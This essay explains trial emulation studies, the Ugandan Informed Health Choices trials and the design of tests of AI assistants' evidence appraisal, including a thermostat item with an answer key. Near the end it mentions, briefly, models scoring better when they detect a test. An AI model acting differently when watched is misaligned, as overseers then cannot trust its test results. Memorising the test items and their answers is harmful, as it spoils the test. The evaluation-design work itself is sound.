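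For each trial, the researchers planned a study that copied it as closely as three American insurance databases allowed. They found patients who met the trial's entry rules and had just started either the drug or a comparison drug. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics and published the plan before checking how patients on each drug fared. This method is called target trial emulation.

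| Agreement with the trial | All 32 | 16 close emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough for chance to explain | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Even perfect emulations wouldn't score 100% in the third row. Suppose a database study and a trial estimate the same effect with equal precision and no bias. Each has its own chance error, so the gap between them has a standard error √2 times the trial's. The study's estimate then falls inside the trial's interval about 83% of the time. The 88% for close emulations is therefore about as good as anyone could expect, but it comes from 16 pairs, and the researchers defined "close" only after doing the emulations.

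### Why the others diverged

Some pairs disagreed because the trial and the database study estimated different effects. In IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, flare-ups were 15% less frequent with the new treatment, but in the database study they were 13% more frequent. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance treatment when they were randomly assigned, which can itself cause flare-ups for a while. The database study couldn't reproduce that interruption.

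Insurance records also don't show which drugs patients take in hospital, so the database studies missed the start of treatment for three trials in which it began there. In three other trials the benefit came late, but ordinary patients stop taking their drugs sooner than trial participants do. The database studies of those trials followed patients for only 4 to 18 months, compared with 24 to 36 months in the trials.

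Confounding probably contributed too. Nobody in an insurance database takes a placebo, so the researchers used patients on another drug that shouldn't affect the outcome as the comparison group. For three diabetes trials, this was a much cheaper, older drug, and its users probably differed in income and other ways that aren't in the records. In one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the tested drug had no effect on the rate of serious heart problems, but the database study found a 19% reduction.

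Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, could explain almost all the variation beyond chance among 29 of the pairs with three features: starting treatment in hospital, stopping maintenance treatment and delayed effects. They chose these from ten candidates after fitting all 1,024 possible combinations, which gave them many opportunities to fit noise. The explanation held up poorly in a larger collection of 106 pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, which Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gathered in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. The features in the 2026 paper's final model explained only about 10% of the variation, and stopping maintenance treatment made no difference. The correlation between emulations and trials was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close emulations.

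### Turning the pairs into labels

A tester can turn a pair into a question by hiding the trial. The assistant reads how the database study chose its patients, what it compared and what it adjusted for, then states the probability that the trial agrees. The tester scores the answer against the trial's result, so the score doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Across the 32 pairs, an assistant that always stated a 75% chance of agreement on significance would get a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). An assistant that recognised the close emulations, and stated 94% for them and 56% for the rest, would get 0.15.

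The project also calculated each result before matching the patients, giving a more confounded version of the same study. The figures below are hazard ratios, meaning the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group.

| Trial | Database study, unmatched | Database study, matched | Trial (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug, heart problems) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
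| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes drug, heart problems) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis drug, fractures) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 (0.42 to 0.83) |
| EINSTEIN DVT (blood thinner, clots in the legs) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.68 (0.44 to 1.04) |
| EINSTEIN PE (same blood thinner, clots in the lungs) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.12 (0.75 to 1.68) |

A seller using only the unmatched figures could truthfully advertise that people on LEADER's drug had 43% fewer serious heart problems, although the trial found 13% fewer. For HORIZON-PFT, the unmatched figures understated the drug's benefit. Users of the osteoporosis drug seemed to break slightly more bones, probably because doctors prescribe it to people whose bones are already fragile.

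Thirty of the studies produced a single combined estimate. After matching, 21 of these estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval, but 13 did before matching, so a poor method often gave an acceptable answer. If the label records only whether the estimate agreed with the trial, a model gets rewarded for trusting a bad comparison that happened to come out right. A trainer should also record what the evidence justified at the time.

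A single trial's result is also an imperfect label. The two EINSTEIN trials tested the same drug with almost the same design, and their database studies gave similar estimates of 0.75 and 0.67. Only the first counts as confirmed, but the two trials' results differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain why the labels differ. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that they assumed each trial was right, and they cite research in which 35% of reanalyses of trial data disagreed with the original. When several trials have tested the same question, their combined result is a better label.

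The researchers finished two of the emulations before the trials' results were public, and both agreed with their trials on every measure. One agreement was easy to achieve because the PRONOUNCE trial had a wide confidence interval, from 0.59 to 2.79. Pairs in which the emulation was finished first are still the most useful kind for testing language models, since a model can't have memorised a result that didn't exist when its training ended.

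About a hundred pairs could support a test but not much training. Training on these pairs would also make a model too trusting, because experts designed the emulations with a care that few sellers take. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews that compared observational drug studies with trials. The average difference was small, but 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences labelled "extreme" in the paper. Observational studies published before the corresponding trial may resemble vendor evidence more closely. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 such comparisons, in which the observational studies markedly overestimated how far treatments reduced deaths.

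### What the children in Uganda learned

The Informed Health Choices project wrote questions that can be answered from the principles of a fair comparison, without the results of a later trial. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools and its one-year follow-up. In half of the schools, teachers used a comic-book story to teach nine 80-minute lessons to children aged about 10 to 12. The lessons covered 12 ideas, including that personal stories are unreliable evidence, that conflicting interests can lead to misleading claims, and that the groups in a comparison need to be alike.

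The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each idea. A child who guessed throughout would get 39% right on average.

| | Schools with lessons | Schools without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, end of term | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Average score, a year later | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Passed (at least 13 of 24), end of term | 69% | 27% |
| Passed, a year later | 80% | 51% |
| Both questions right on comparing like with like, a year later | 29% | 12% |
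| Said they had thought about the basis of the last treatment claim they heard | 54% | 49% |

The lessons clearly improved test scores. Only 62% of the children in schools with lessons and 45% of the others took the test again after a year, but even under a worst-case assumption about the missing children, those in schools with lessons averaged 6.4 points higher. The idea closest to confounding, comparing like with like, was the hardest for the children who had the lessons. They did better than the other children on an idea the lessons hadn't covered, that an outcome can go along with a treatment without being caused by it.

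Later versions for secondary schools also had lasting effects. After a year, 50.5% of the Rwandan students who had the lessons passed, compared with 19.5% of those who did not, according to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. In Uganda the figures were 53% and 33%, according to *One‑year follow‑up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention*.

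There is much less evidence that the primary school lessons changed real decisions. The difference in the last row of the table could be due to chance. Children who had the lessons were somewhat less likely to say either that they were very sure of the last claim they had heard or that they couldn't judge it (45% compared with 56%). These are the children's own reports, and *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017), the first account of the trial, left effects on actual health choices to future research. The large gain on the test and the small changes in reported behaviour resemble the recognition–use gap, but children's memories of a claim are also a noisier measure than a test score.

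One of these measures would also have missed over-discounting. Nsangi and colleagues checked whether each child's confidence in the last claim fitted what the child thought the claim was based on. If the child thought it was based on a research comparison, they accepted both "very sure" and "not very sure". For any other basis, they accepted only an unsure answer. A child who doubted everything could therefore have got full marks. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* describes the framework the project has since developed for possible harms from such teaching.

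### The question bank and language models

The test questions come from a bank, the Claim Evaluation Tools. Its developers validated it for children and adults in rich and poor countries, according to *Feasibility of contextualizing the Informed Health Choices learning resources in Italy*. *Measurement of critical health literacy in primary school pupils* reports a recent Polish validation.

Nobody appears to have published a test of language models on this bank. In a related experiment, *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025), seven models judged health claims that regulators had authorised or journalists had checked. A model can do well on that task by remembering which claims are true, without being able to appraise a study.

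Running the bank on current models would be cheap, but the leading ones would probably get nearly everything right. The questions are short and written for schoolchildren, and some may have appeared in training data. Reusing questions is also risky. Average scores in the schools without lessons rose by ten points in a year. Nsangi and colleagues couldn't explain the rise, but considered whether the children had learned from taking the test the first time. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same questions runs a similar risk.

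### One thermostat, four pages

A full test item can follow the pattern of the earlier sleep-capsule pages, with a recommendation followed by an explanation. Suppose a company advertises that "homes with our thermostat used 12% less gas last winter than homes without it." The user spends $1,000 a year on gas, plans to stay in the home for three more winters, and can have the thermostat fitted for $180. The request also includes the fact that about one in five such devices delivers the saving it advertises.

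Each assistant sees one of four pages. All have the same photographs, tone and length, and report meter readings from 600 homes, 300 with the thermostat and 300 without. They differ only in how the company explains which homes had the thermostat.

| Page | How the company chose the homes | Quality | Correct advice at $180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "We randomly assigned 300 of 600 volunteer homes to get it before winter." | Sound | Buy |
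| B | "600 homes ordered it. We could fit only 300 before winter, so we drew lots." | Sound | Buy |
| C | "We compared 300 randomly selected customers with 300 randomly selected other homes." | Confounded | Don't buy |
| D | "We compared 300 customers with 300 other homes on the same streets." | Confounded | Don't buy |

If the thermostat works, it saves $120 a year, or $360 over three winters. Buying it makes sense if the probability that it works is above 180/360, or 0.5. With the Bayes factors from the earlier examples, that probability is 0.80 for pages A and B and 0.23 for pages C and D.

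Pages B and C are meant to catch an assistant that only looks for the word "random". On page C, the company randomly chose which customers to measure, but the customers chose to buy the thermostat and may have added insulation in the same year.

The tester then repeats the item at a price of $60. The probability now has to exceed only 0.17, so the correct advice is to buy on all four pages. An assistant that rejects pages C and D at this price is over-discounting.

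After recording the recommendation, the tester asks why the assistant trusts or doubts the 12%. On pages C and D, the assistant should mention that the households with the thermostat had chosen to buy it. On pages A and B, it should mention that chance decided which households got it. It can also note that one winter is a short trial, but it loses marks for inventing self-selection. The tester scores the explanation separately from the recommendation. An assistant that recommends the thermostat at $180 on page D but then explains the confounding has the recognition–use gap. One that gives the right advice with a wrong explanation may have been lucky.

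Some assistants will tell the user to ask for more information first. That can be good advice on page D, where last year's meter readings would help. The tester should count these replies separately on every page, because an assistant that always gives this advice isn't distinguishing good evidence from bad.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Suppose a full test has 50 sound claims and 50 flawed ones, at prices where the user should buy only the products with sound evidence. Sensitivity is the share of flawed claims that the assistant advises against. Specificity is the share of sound claims that it accepts. A standard way to combine them, called Youden's index, is:

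J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

| Assistant | Flawed claims rejected | Sound claims accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 + 0.00 − 1 = 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.00 + 1.00 − 1 = 0 |
| Suspicious | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.90 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.40 |
| Careful | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60 |

The assistant that rejects everything catches every flaw but scores 0. With equal numbers of sound and flawed claims, plain accuracy would rank the four assistants in the same order. The index is more useful when the numbers are unequal. On the earlier training set of 80 bad products and 20 good ones, rejecting everything would be 80% accurate, but J would still be 0.

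The index weights the two errors equally. That is right for the $180 thermostat, because a buyer loses $180 by buying a useless one and misses a net saving of $180 by passing up a good one. For a drug with dangerous side effects, the tester should weight each error by the harm it would cause.

With only a hundred claims in the test, the scores of 0.40 and 0.60 each have a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could explain the difference between the suspicious assistant and the careful one. Wrong labels also lower the scores. If the tester mislabelled a tenth of the claims on each side, a perfect assistant would score only 0.80.

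*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested how models respond to criticism and scored both kinds of error. Five older models answered 1,000 questions from CausalT5k, the causal reasoning benchmark. Another language model, which did not know the correct answers, then checked whether each answer's reasoning supported its conclusion. The model that had answered could revise its answer after reading the criticism. Chang and Geng counted how often criticism corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a model abandon a right one.

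In the version with the most detailed criticism, the audit detected 83% of GPT-4o's errors, but GPT-4o also abandoned 22% of its correct answers. Its accuracy fell from 51.8% to about 49.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Counting only the detected errors would have made the audit look very successful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned a similar share of its correct answers, but it corrected enough wrong ones to raise its accuracy by 8 percentage points.

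The models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected, as in the CausalT5k results above. A separate model detected the errors, so the models may not have accepted its criticism.

The results also depended on the judge. Criticism seemed to cause a net gain of 30 correct answers when GPT-4o judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but a net loss of 11 when GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The thermostat test avoids this problem for the recommendation, because a program can record whether the assistant advised buying. The explanation still needs a judge, and the tester should check a sample of those judgements by hand.

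### Ways the test could mislead

A model that has read about Prevagen or POM Wonderful can reject their advertisements without appraising anything. The results of RCT-DUPLICATE are also public. To check for memory, the tester can ask for a judgement without showing the study, as suggested earlier, or change the study's result. For example, the page could describe a jellyfish-protein supplement whose trial succeeded among all 218 participants. A model that relied on memory would probably still reject it. Invented products avoid this problem, but background knowledge no longer helps with them, which is also a drawback of ACED's random roles.

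Labels set by experts reflect the experts' disagreements. In the thermostat test, the writer decides how the homes got their thermostats, so appraisers don't have to work out whether the comparison was confounded, but they may still disagree about how much the confounding matters. The tester could ask ten appraisers for the highest price at which they would recommend buying from page D. If their answers ranged from $60 to $110, an assistant shouldn't lose marks for setting its limit at $90.

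A model may also appraise evidence more carefully when it detects a test. A short page with one flaw, followed by a request to buy or not, looks like an exam question. The tester could place the same page in a long shopping task, among delivery dates and reviews, and compare the scores. A lower score in the long task might only mean that the extra material distracted the model. A third version, equally long but openly labelled as a test, would help separate the effect of distraction from the effect of detecting a test.

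Sellers can also learn the test's cues. If assistants reward the phrase "randomly selected", more companies will use it, as on page C. Before relying on a model, a developer could have an AI seller rewrite every flawed page to win as many recommendations as possible without stating anything false. If J fell from 0.60 to 0.20 on the rewritten pages, the assistant would have been responding mostly to the wording. The developer should keep some pages secret and write new ones regularly, because sellers can study any page that becomes public.

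Even a careful reader can't tell from a seller's page alone that the seller lied about randomising its trial. Some test items should therefore include a public registry entry or a reply from the company that contradicts the page, and the tester should record whether the assistant looks for it before recommending the product.
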